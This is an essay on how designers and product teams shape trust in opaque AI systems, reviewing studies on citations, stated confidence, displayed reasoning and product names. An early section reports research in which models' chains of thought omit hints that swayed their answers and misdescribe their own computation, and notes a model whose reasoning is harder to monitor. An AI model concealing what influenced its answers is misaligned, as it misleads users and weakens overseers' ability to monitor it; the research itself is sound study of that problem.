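# The responsibility of designers and product teams for overseeing opaque AI systems

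## Opaque systems, interfaces and the meaning of trust

An AI system is opaque when its users, and often its makers, cannot inspect or explain how it turns inputs into outputs. Chatbots that run on large language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce text) are the most familiar case. Other opaque systems suggest diagnoses to doctors, help to steer cars, or carry out tasks on a person's computer as software agents. People use such a system through its interface, which includes everything that lets them see, instruct, check or stop it, from the answer on the screen to the warning light on a dashboard. A product team of designers, user researchers, product managers and engineers decides what the interface contains and when to release the product.

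The claim examined here is that designers and product teams share responsibility for overseeing opaque AI systems. The argument is that people who cannot inspect a system judge it largely by what the product shows them, so a product team's choices affect how much they trust the system and how easily they notice its errors. Oversight means monitoring the system in use and having the power to correct, stop or reverse it.

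Some designers claim this responsibility for their own profession. In UXPA Magazine's *Ethical by Design*, the designer Lucas Peixoto argues that user-experience professionals "must act as the system's conscience", and in February 2026 a contributor to the trade magazine UXmatters called on designers to become stewards of whole systems. Both are opinion pieces, and a profession's view of its own importance is weak evidence. Testing the claim first requires understanding why nobody can simply look inside these systems.

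### Where opacity comes from

Some opacity comes from secrecy. Companies usually withhold their models' training data and much else about how the models work, because competitors could copy them and because people who know a system's rules can get around them. A bank that published exactly which payments trigger its fraud alarm, for example, would help fraudsters. Secrecy affects product teams as well as the public, because many products run on a model built by another company, the upstream developer. A team that rents such a model over the internet sees its inputs and outputs but little of what happens in between. A law, a contract or an audit can remove this kind of opacity, at least for people entitled to see the information.

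Disclosure helps only readers who can use it. A patient given the complete code of a symptom checker would probably learn nothing from it, and the same goes for figures that companies publish freely. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) ask what a score of 85% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, means to an everyday user. A product team can do a good deal to help users who lack expertise by describing a system's known strengths and failures in plain words.

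Nobody writes down the rules that a language model follows. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs improve, and the methods the model learns are spread across those numbers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) states that the company does not understand how models do most of the things they do. Its tools for looking inside a model captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and at the time a person needed a few hours to make sense of the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. Publishing the numbers or teaching people statistics would not solve this problem, because it comes from the model's scale.

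### Why a model's own explanation does not remove it

A user might ask a chatbot how it arrived at an answer, and it will readily explain. "Reasoning" models also write out a long series of steps, called the chain of thought, before they reply.

Researchers at Anthropic traced how their model Claude computed 36 + 59 and compared this with Claude's own explanation. One path estimated the size of the answer while a parallel path worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked how it had reached the result, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. They guess that the model developed its own way of adding but learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain theirs. For a harder problem, the cosine of a large number, Claude described a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it inside the model. For the square root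 of 0.64, the written steps did match the internal ones.

Other researchers test explanations without examining the model's internal workings. They give the model a multiple-choice question and add a hint that points to one of the options. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In earlier tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test with 498 questions and 12 open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, and found that the share of cases mentioning the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

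In a side result that matters more for interfaces, Young counted keywords and found that the models acknowledged the hint about 87.5% of the time in their thinking text but only about 28.6% of the time in their answers. Young suspects that the models suppress the admission, but it may be missing simply because answers are short and leave most things out. Either way, a product that hides the thinking text behind a click, or omits it, also hides most of the passages where a user could have learned that a hint swayed the answer.

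These percentages are less certain than they look. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises the more fundamental objection that a text may mention a hint during a final check even though the hint played no part in the reasoning, and that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Counting mentions may therefore overstate the problem. The objection is based on experiments with small and medium-sized models, and it doesn't apply to the arithmetic case, where the researchers compared the explanation with the computation itself.

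The question remains open for newer models. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, a September 2026 preprint, summarises the earlier studies as showing that reasoning models describe their reasoning more faithfully than other models do but remain "far from perfect". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's and that auditors need methods beyond reading it. A chain of thought can be good evidence of how a model reached its answer, but the user has no way of telling when it is.

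### The layers of an AI product

Several layers separate the model from the person using it, and different people make the decisions about each. In a pharmacy chain's chatbot for questions about medicines, for example, the bottom layer is the model, which an upstream developer trained and decides when to change or withdraw. The pharmacy's product team decides which model to rent, which questions to use it for, and how thoroughly to test a new version before switching to it.

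The next layer consists of instructions and retrieved data. With every question, the software sends the model fixed instructions that users normally never see, such as to keep to medicines and to send emergencies to a doctor. It also sends passages retrieved from a source such as a library of package leaflets. Engineers and product managers usually write the instructions, while pharmacists or other specialists choose the library. An out-of-date leaflet can produce a wrong answer however good the model is, and the customer cannot tell whether the model or the leaflet caused the error.

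Designers and user researchers have the most say over the interface, including whether an answer arrives with its source, how the product words a warning, and whether a human pharmacist is one tap away. Product managers set the priorities and can overrule them. The last layer is logging and feedback, which covers records of what people asked, what the system answered and what they did next, as well as channels for reporting errors. Engineers build this layer, lawyers limit what it may keep, and managers decide whether anybody reads it. Designers shape it too, often without meaning to. The UXmatters article gives the example of a writing assistant with a Dismiss button. A user who clicks it may have disliked the tone, spotted a false fact or wanted no more interruptions, but the log records only the dismissal.

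That essay divides the product into five layers (signals, interpretation, confidence logic, output, feedback) and describes work for designers in each. It advises that the product act by itself when the system is 99% sure, suggest and ask at 70%, and leave the matter to the user at 40%. The interface therefore depends on the underlying system's ability to estimate its confidence. The advice is sensible for a fraud detector that computes a probability. For language models, however, researchers still find it hard to compute uncertainty reliably, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, so designers have no reliable number to display.

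Many of designers' decisions concern information architecture: how a team organises, labels, orders and links the information in a product, including what it puts one click away and what it hides. These decisions may not change how a screen looks. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot has drawn on a leaflet from 2019. The team can print that date beside the answer, put it in a source panel that opens on a click, or leave it out. The model, the leaflet and the answer are the same in all three versions, but the customer's chance of noticing that the source is out of date varies greatly. UXmatters gives a clinical example, in which a tentative diagnosis can be shown prominently to the doctor or placed in the fine print.

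### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Long before chatbots, cockpits and control rooms presented engineers with the problem of trusting machines they could not fully understand. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) reviewed that research, and its distinctions still underlie the work on AI. It opens with cases of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

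Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, "will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the system delivers. Beliefs about the system shape the attitude, which shapes an intention, but people can act on that intention only if circumstances allow, and often they do not. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Someone with little confidence in their own skill may also rely on a machine they doubt. Product teams therefore cannot infer what people do with a chatbot's answers from a survey in which they say they trust it, or infer trust from a log of accepted answers, since the users may only have been in a hurry.

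A system's trustworthiness is how far it deserves trust for a given task. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches trustworthiness. Trust that exceeds trustworthiness is overtrust, which leads people to use a system where it fails, and trust that falls short is distrust, which leads them to leave good help unused. Trust also needs what they call resolution, meaning that it changes appreciably when capability does, and specificity, meaning that it attaches to a particular function or moment and not just to the system as a whole. If a customer trusts a pharmacy's chatbot equally on opening hours and on drug interactions, that trust lacks specificity. It might be about right overall and still mislead them about drug interactions, where a wrong answer could hurt them.

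On this account, people base their trust on information about a system's performance (what it has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers made it). Opacity removes most of the information about process. Users can still judge performance, but only if they later find out whether an answer was right, and a person who asks a chatbot about a rash may never find out. Users therefore rely heavily on the display. Lee and See report that trust in websites often followed surface features with no obvious link to what the system could do. For instance, a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy. Experiments on AI products have since tested such trust cues, the features of a presentation that users take as signs of reliability.

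The methods that perform best can be the hardest to understand, and no choice of layout removes this trade-off. Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes serve people better because they can tell when to rely on it.

### Two error rates and a worked example

Since reliance is behaviour, researchers can count it. Overreliance means accepting outputs that are wrong; underreliance means rejecting outputs that are right. Each has its own rate:

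- overreliance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs
- underreliance rate = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

In a hypothetical example, a system gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a user judges the same answers through three interfaces. With interface A, the user accepts 60 of the right answers and rejects 10 of the wrong ones, which makes 70 correct judgments.

| | Interface A | Interface B | Interface C |
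|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 60 | 72 | 72 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| All answers accepted (of 100) | 70 | 88 | 78 |
| Correct judgments (of 100) | 70 | 76 | 86 |
| Underreliance rate | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Overreliance rate | 50% | 80% | 30% |

Interface B leads to six more correct judgments than A because it makes the user readier to accept answers. The user accepts twelve more right answers, but also six more wrong ones. The total doesn't show this because right answers are so common. A user who accepted everything unread would score 80, better than with A or B, with an overreliance rate of 100%. When a system is right most of the time, people can score higher on a simple count of correct judgments by not checking.

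Whether B improves on A depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Moving from A to B avoids 12 wrongful rejections but adds 6 wrongful acceptances, so B is better only if accepting a wrong answer does less than twice the harm of rejecting a right one. That may well be true for film recommendations, but it would be hard to defend for doses of a medicine. Interface C is better than A however the two errors are weighed, because with C the user accepts more right answers and fewer wrong ones. C is also the only one of the three with which the user distinguishes right answers from wrong ones reasonably well. With B the user accepts 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, a gap of 10 percentage points, compared with 25 points for A and 60 for C.

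Reliance is harder to measure in real use than in the example. A user who accepts a system's answer may not have relied on it, because they might have given the same answer anyway. For this reason, Ibrahim and colleagues explain, some experiments record a person's first answer and count how often people switch to the system's. Counting is even harder in conversation, where a reply can be partly right, a user can keep one paragraph and drop the next, and a question about a career or a quarrel has no agreed correct answer. For such uses, they would look at outcomes, such as whether the person reached their goal, if necessary days or weeks later. The example also leaves out the effort of checking. Lee and See accept that relying on an imperfect system can be reasonable even though some errors go unnoticed, so an overreliance rate of zero is not always worth the checking it would require. Still,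 where someone can establish afterwards which outputs were right, as with a drug dose or a line of code, the two rates provide information that a single score does not.

They also show what is wrong with "more trust" as a design goal. A team that measured trust by acceptance would choose B, with which the user accepts 88 answers and catches 4 of the 20 errors. Lee and See's first piece of design advice is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." Even conscientious people can easily aim for greater trust when they have a product to launch. In UXPA Magazine, Peixoto recalls an AI tool whose recommendations the intended users, business executives, did not trust. His team responded by improving the user experience rather than the algorithm. They added panels with the three data points that most influenced a recommendation, and sliders that changed the forecast as the user moved them.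 These features may well have helped the executives to question the tool. But Peixoto doesn't report how many of the recommendations were right, or how many of the wrong ones the executives accepted before and after the change, so readers can't tell whether the team had built something like B or something like C.

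## How citations, stated confidence and displayed reasoning change trust

A chatbot's reply usually includes an explanation and often a few links. Its wording may sound more or less sure, and some products also display the model's chain of thought. Each of these is a trust cue that a product team can add, remove or reword without changing the answer. A cue may raise acceptance of right and wrong answers alike, like interface B in the earlier example, or help people tell right answers from wrong ones, like interface C.

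### Links to sources

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, built a website on which 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, people saw no links, one link or five. Some of those who saw links got pages that a Google search had found for that answer, while others got links picked at random from those for other people's questions. The search took place after ChatGPT had answered, so even the links found for an answer did not show where ChatGPT had got its information.

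Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers with links more than answers without, and that five links raised trust no more than one did. People trusted answers with random links less than answers with valid ones. They write in their abstract that even random links raised trust, but the direct comparison in their main text is less clear, since it covers only random links that people had checked. Average trust was 7.55 for those answers and 7.73 for answers without links, and the difference was not statistically significant.

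Participants checked the links for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, even though the researchers counted moving the mouse over a link as a check. The links appeared as small numbers, and this movement displayed the web address but not the page. Of the 197 people who saw links, 83 checked at least once. Trust ratings were lower for the answers whose links people checked, which Ding and colleagues connect with the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. The lower ratings don't show that checking reduced trust, because participants chose when to check, and someone who already doubts an answer has more reason to look at its links.

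Ding and colleagues measured trust but did not record which of ChatGPT's answers were right, so the extra trust may have been deserved. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that can distinguish deserved from undeserved trust. The researchers gave 308 people factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. People also saw a reply from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. The reply came alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links, or with both. The researchers then counted how often people submitted the same answer as Theta. The last two rows of this table follow from their figures.

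| | Bare answer | Explanation | Sources | Explanation and sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Difference (percentage points) | −11.0 | −4.6 | +5.2 | +3.0 |
| Correct final answers overall | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

People accepted so many wrong answers partly because Kim and colleagues picked questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what people already believed. The acceptance rates are therefore a poor guide to everyday use, but the columns can be compared with one another. Adding sources to a bare answer raised acceptance of right answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by about 10, though people still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers.

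Some of this improvement came from reading the sources. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but opened none. Since people chose whether to click, those who did may have been more careful and done better anyway. Even they got most of these questions wrong, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link.

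Other people reacted to whether an answer had links at all. In closing comments, 29 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta's answer when it had no links, and 45 that they had done so when the linked pages contradicted it. Treating a missing link as a warning works only if products attach links mainly to sound answers. If a product attaches links to every answer, the rule is useless, and nobody who follows it would notice. Links also made people surer of their own final answers, even when Theta was wrong (5.43 on a seven-point scale, against 4.92 for the answer alone).

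This experiment tested a favourable case, because its sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation of AI search engines which found that inaccurate sources and unsupported statements were common. Users can't tell whether a linked page supports an answer until they open it.

### What helps people who do check

Most people in these two experiments didn't open the links, so the results show little about which kind of evidence best helps someone who reads it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explicitly asked 162 people to check details that an AI system had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a standard search method ranked as most relevant, and another read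 an explanation written by a language model. The researchers left out articles for which a participant had hardly used the material, so their results describe people who looked at the evidence.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so a product team that measured only accuracy might choose the AI explanation, which was fastest. However, Irons and colleagues report that people with the AI explanation caught far fewer of the wrong answers. The size of the difference can be estimated from their averages. Acceptance includes right and wrong answers accepted, while accuracy includes right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected. Subtracting accuracy from acceptance cancels out the right answers and leaves 0.3 × (2w − 1), where w is the share of wrong answers that people accepted. For the group with the AI explanation, this is 0.865 − 0.808 = 0.057, so w is about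 0.60.

| | Full article | Retrieved paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted (derived) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected (derived) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

With the AI explanation, people missed more than twice as many errors as they did with the full article, but they also rejected almost no right answers, which made up for it in their average accuracy. People caught the most errors with the retrieved paragraphs but also rejected about one right answer in six, perhaps because three paragraphs did not always contain enough to confirm it. Irons and colleagues suggest a similar reason. In an exploratory analysis, the kind of evidence made no difference to accuracy on simple details such as a location, but people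 judged lists and summaries more accurately with the full article than with the AI explanation.

The study's set-up probably made the AI explanations more misleading than they had to be. The researchers instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes argued against those. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. Participants therefore read arguments for the answers believing they were checks. A product that generates a justification and labels it as a check would mislead its users in the same way.

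People who saw the explanation also trusted the AI that had produced the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7 for trust, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups. They trusted the explanation itself no more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs. The participants were members of the public with no stake in the data, and Irons and colleagues expect that professional curators might accept such explanations less readily.

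### Explanations and the flaws people notice in them

The explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment were also arguments for the answer, not records of how the model had reached it. The researchers had asked ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, whether the answer was right or wrong. Adding such an explanation to a bare answer raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by about 5.

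Whether explanations or sources work better depends on how often the system is right. People shown only an explanation accepted 4.8 percentage points more of the right answers than people shown only sources, but also 14.6 points more of the wrong ones. In the experiment, where half the replies were wrong, sources clearly led to more correct final answers. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate system, the explanation would do better on a simple count of correct judgments once more than about 75% of the replies were right, just as interface B did better than interface A.

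Explanations also made participants less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When a wrong answer came without an explanation or sources, participants said they would ask one in 65.3% of cases, compared with 47.1% when it came with sources alone and 27.6% when it came with an explanation. Follow-up questions are one of the easiest ways to expose a chatbot's errors, so an explanation that satisfies readers can make them less likely to discover a mistake.

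Sometimes, however, an explanation contradicts its own answer. Theta answered yes to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would mean that Brazil has roughly half the continent's population. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers had contradictions like this. People accepted the wrong answer in 69.7% of cases when they read one of these, and in 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Kim and colleagues did not insert the contradictions, so the difference may be partly due to the three questions in which they occurred. Still, 19 participants mentioned contradictions as a reason for disagreeing. Kim and colleagues suggest that interfaces could highlight contradictions, and they warn that people may miss one in a long or specialised text.

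Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested which flaws people notice in a model's reasoning. They showed each of 800 participants a picture and a short scenario, with a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the conduct in it was acceptable. They had added a contradiction to some versions of the reasoning, added an invented detail to others, and removed a necessary step from others. When asked whether the reasoning contained an error, participants said yes for 69.0% of the contradictions and 66.3% of the invented details, but only 39.4% of the omissions. They also said yes for 15.5% of the texts with no planted flaw, so the 39.4% probably includes some guesses.

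Omissions are harder to notice than contradictions, which put two incompatible statements on the screen. Park and colleagues report that omissions were also the most frequent flaw in the reasoning that six models of this type produced on their own. People probably notice fewer errors in ordinary use than in the experiment, where being asked whether there was an error prompted them to look for one. The experiment also concerned moral judgments, on which readers have their own opinions. People who agreed with the verdict tended to trust the system more and to report fewer errors in its reasoning.

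### Stated confidence and the length of an answer

A product could also tell people directly how likely an answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well users can tell how uncertain a model is. In total, 301 people read answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o gave to exam or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model assigned to its answer, which users normally don't see.

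The researchers measured how well each set of probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones. The score is how often a randomly chosen right answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a perfect judge would score 1 and a coin toss 0.5. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who had read the models' usual explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed very little of it to readers. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions.

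In a further experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations of varying length that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence in the answers rose with each step in stated certainty, and also with length. They had more confidence in long explanations, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, than in short ones of 24 to 34 words. They had the least confidence in a nine-word sentence that gave only the answer and the degree of certainty. The extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word sentence, a difference too small to favour either. A team that lets its chatbot write at length may therefore be raising trust without having decided to.

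Steyvers and colleagues then used the judgments they had already collected to estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal probability. They kept only the judgments in which a low-probability answer happened to come with doubtful wording, or a high-probability answer with confident wording. In these cases, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

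People's own answers to the exam questions did not improve, though. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Most lacked the knowledge to do better. An honest warning that an answer is doubtful is most useful to someone who can then check it, for example by looking it up or asking a pharmacist, but participants in this experiment could only guess. A product team that adds such warnings therefore also has to decide what a user can do next.

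The experiment partly answers the objection that designers have no reliable number to display. When a question had four options, or an answer of two or three words, the model's internal probabilities helped indicate whether its answer was correct. But a long reply about a rash or a contract has no single answer to which a probability could apply. The method also requires access to the internal probabilities. Teams without it have to prompt the model for its confidence in words or as a percentage, which was less accurate in research cited by Steyvers and colleagues.

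Confident wording can also do harm that a trust survey would miss. Park and colleagues presented their reasoning texts in a confident tone (with phrases such as "without doubt"), a neutral one ("likely") and a hedged one ("perhaps" or "might"). Compared with the neutral tone, the confident tone reduced the odds that a reader reported an error by nearly 40%, by the study's estimate, but hardly changed readers' agreement with the verdict or their stated trust. The effect on trust was much weaker than in Steyvers and colleagues' work, perhaps because Park and colleagues varied the tone of the argument rather than how sure the model said it was of its answer. In either case, confidence that does not match the system's reliability gives readers an unjustified reason to be less careful.

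### What displayed reasoning does to its readers

Many products now let people watch or open the model's chain of thought. Young and others found that this text is an uncertain guide to how the model reached its answer. It could still help readers spot a mistake, because a faulty step is visible whether or not the model used it.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested this in a case where people had a good reason to overrule the system. They asked 752 people to act as hiring managers and decide on 40 candidates. For each candidate, participants first decided alone, then saw an AI system's recommendation and made a final decision, earning money if it was correct. For the first 20 candidates, they saw only ratings for education and experience. For the rest, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted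 for more than either of the others in the formula that determined the correct decision. The AI system never had this rating, and the researchers told participants so.

Some participants saw only a spinner with the words "AI is thinking". Others read either a brief version of the model's reasoning, with one line of argument, or an extensive version with three. In the second half, people's final decisions agreed with the AI system's recommendation in 77.3% of cases without reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. Steyvers and colleagues found that length had an effect, but here the extra reasoning made almost no difference, possibly because one complete argument was enough.

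The reasoning could not have contained anything about personality fit. People had just received a reason to depart from the recommendation, yet they followed it in about four more decisions per hundred when the reasoning was displayed. The increase is modest but harder to excuse than a general rise in trust, because participants knew what the system lacked and had made up their minds before seeing its advice.

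How much this reduced their accuracy is less certain. Chen and colleagues report that the personality rating raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, but only by 16.2 points with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning. They conclude that the reasoning kept people from using what they knew. But these gains are differences between the two halves of the experiment, and they also report that displayed reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half, so part of the smaller gain may come from higher initial accuracy. The task was also artificial, with a formula for the correct answer, and experienced recruiters might rely more on their own knowledge.

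### Traces, summaries and arguments on both sides

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several ways of presenting a model's reasoning. They recruited high-school graduates, 25 for each presentation, and showed each of them eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a demanding Indian university entrance exam. The model's answer was right for four problems and wrong for four. Participants had to judge which, and they earned a bonus for every correct judgment. They saw the answer alone or with one of four additions:

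- the full trace, meaning the complete reasoning text of the model DeepSeek-R1;
- a summary of that trace, similar to what users of the leading commercial products see;
- a one-sided explanation that argued for the answer;
- a two-sided explanation that argued both for and against it.

The abstract calls traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative" and two-sided explanations the only kind that helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. The paper's tables don't support such a sharp contrast.

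| | Answer alone | Full trace | Summary | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 60.4% | 75.0% | 66.0% | 74.0% | 67.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 54.2% | 54.0% | 51.0% | 58.0% | 46.9% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 6.2 | 21.0 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 20.8 |
| Correct judgments | 53.8% | 60.4% | 56.2% | 58.3% | 60.4% |
| "False trust" | 47.3% | 41.9% | 43.6% | 43.9% | 40.9% |

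People judged answers correctly 60.4% of the time with either the full trace or the two-sided explanation, and the gap between how many right and wrong answers they accepted was practically the same. Readers of the full trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and about as many wrong ones, so by these figures the trace did inform them. Two-sided explanations may still be preferable where accepting an error is harmful, because people accepted fewer wrong answers with them, though also fewer right ones.

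Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of a person's accepted answers that were wrong. They write in their introduction that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased it compared with the answer alone. But in their table, false trust is highest for the answer alone and lower with each of the four additions. They acknowledge this in a footnote and attribute it to participants' inability to judge an answer shown by itself. The measure is also a poor guide to overreliance because it falls when people accept more right answers, even if they accept just as many wrong ones.

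The overreliance rate, the share of wrong answers that people accepted, is a more direct measure. It can be calculated from another table in the paper, which gives the share of right answers accepted and the share of accepted answers that were right. With the full trace, people accepted 76.0% of right answers, and these made up 57.9% of everything they accepted. At those rates, people shown 100 right and 100 wrong answers would accept about 131, of which 55 would be wrong. The same calculation gives 53 wrong answers accepted with the answer alone and 47 with two-sided explanations. These results differ slightly from the directly stated figures above, but they also indicate that a full trace barely changed how often people accepted wrong answers.

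Even the advantage of two-sided explanations is uncertain with so few people. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers. If those judgments were independent, the seven-point difference between the answer alone and the two-sided explanation would have a standard error of about seven points. The data would then be compatible with anything from a reduction of about 21 points in wrong answers accepted to an increase of about 7. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. To detect a true difference of seven points four times out of five, a study would need around 800 such judgments per group, or 200 people making four each. The rise of about 15 points in right answers accepted with a full trace is somewhat more certain, at roughly twice its standard error. The results are reason enough to test two-sided explanations in a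 larger trial, but they can't rank the five presentations. Irons and colleagues also mention fact-checking research in which presenting arguments on both sides showed promise for reducing overreliance but didn't eliminate it.

Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, which a different model had written afterwards, and for 56.5% of the full traces. They accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful. Their judgments were correct 55.8% and 66.7% of the time, respectively. These subgroups are small and self-selected, but the pattern resembles the effect of Theta's contradictions. Muddled text may have led readers to suspect that something was wrong.

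If so, tidying up the text has a drawback. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) turned long traces into interactive diagrams with short summaries, and 18 participants understood the model's strategy better and with less effort than when they read the raw text. This helps people who need to inspect a trace, but they may not catch more wrong answers, since a clearer account of a bad argument can also be more convincing. A team that condenses or redraws reasoning would have to test error detection separately from comprehension.

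### When trust falls and the text stays the same

Most of the cues discussed so far made people trust a system more, but the interface described in *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) made them more cautious. It breaks a model's answer into single claims, matches them with evidence from the source papers, marks unsupported claims and lists material from the papers that the answer left out. The researchers compared it with a more usual interface, in which clicking a highlight shows the supporting passage. Twenty-six people in research roles at NASA used both interfaces, with the help of a chatbot, to improve AI-written drafts of about 300 words on papers about Mars exploration.

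Trust in the language model averaged 4.22 out of 7 with the usual interface and 3.68 with PaperTrail, but reliance did not measurably change. Martin-Boyle and colleagues calculated reliance from the amount of editing, scoring an untouched draft 1 and a completely rewritten one 0. Reliance averaged 0.73 with the usual interface and 0.75 with PaperTrail. The change in attitude did not automatically change behaviour, as Lee and See's account would predict.

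Martin-Boyle and colleagues write in their abstract that people kept relying on the drafts to avoid a burdensome task. They are more careful in their results, where they offer several possible explanations. Learning the new interface may have taken attention away from editing, for which the researchers had suggested 20 minutes. The interface's openness may have made the whole product seem more trustworthy, even as the model seemed less so. Some users may also have become more trusting and others less. Usability ratings fell from 5.05 to 4.48, which fits the idea that the extra information got in the way. But mental workload ratings were almost identical for the two interfaces, so PaperTrail does not seem to have felt more tiring.

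Behaviour may also have changed in ways the measure could not detect. Rewriting a sound paragraph for style would change the score far more than correcting one important false number. With 26 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate change. Finding out whether PaperTrail reduced overreliance would require counting the errors left in the final texts. The trust questionnaire measured trust in the language model in general, so it cannot show whether people came to doubt the unsupported claims in particular or everything the model wrote.

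## How names, human-like manner and disclaimers change trust

A product's name, way of talking and disclaimers give people an impression of what kind of thing they are dealing with, whereas links, explanations and stated confidence inform them about a single answer. People often get this impression before they see any output, and may apply it to everything the system does. Trust formed this way probably lacks what Lee and See call specificity, because a friendly voice sounds the same whatever the question.

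### What a name promises

Several car makers sell systems that steer, brake and accelerate but require the driver to keep watching the road. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by American car insurers, published a survey of more than 2,000 drivers about five such systems. It gave them the systems' names but not the makers'. Of the drivers asked about Autopilot, Tesla's system, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other four. Yet General Motors had designed one of those four, Super Cruise, for hands-free driving on certain highways, while Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. On this point the names were misleading. Some respondents must have known that Autopilot was Tesla's, so news and advertising, as well as the name, probably influenced their answers. The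 survey also did not measure what people did in the car.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's finding that this marketing was deceptive, but gave Tesla time to correct it and avoid having its licence to sell cars suspended. In February 2026 the department said it would not suspend the licence, because Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California. The case concerned advertising, unlike the Benavides lawsuit, in which a jury held Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash.

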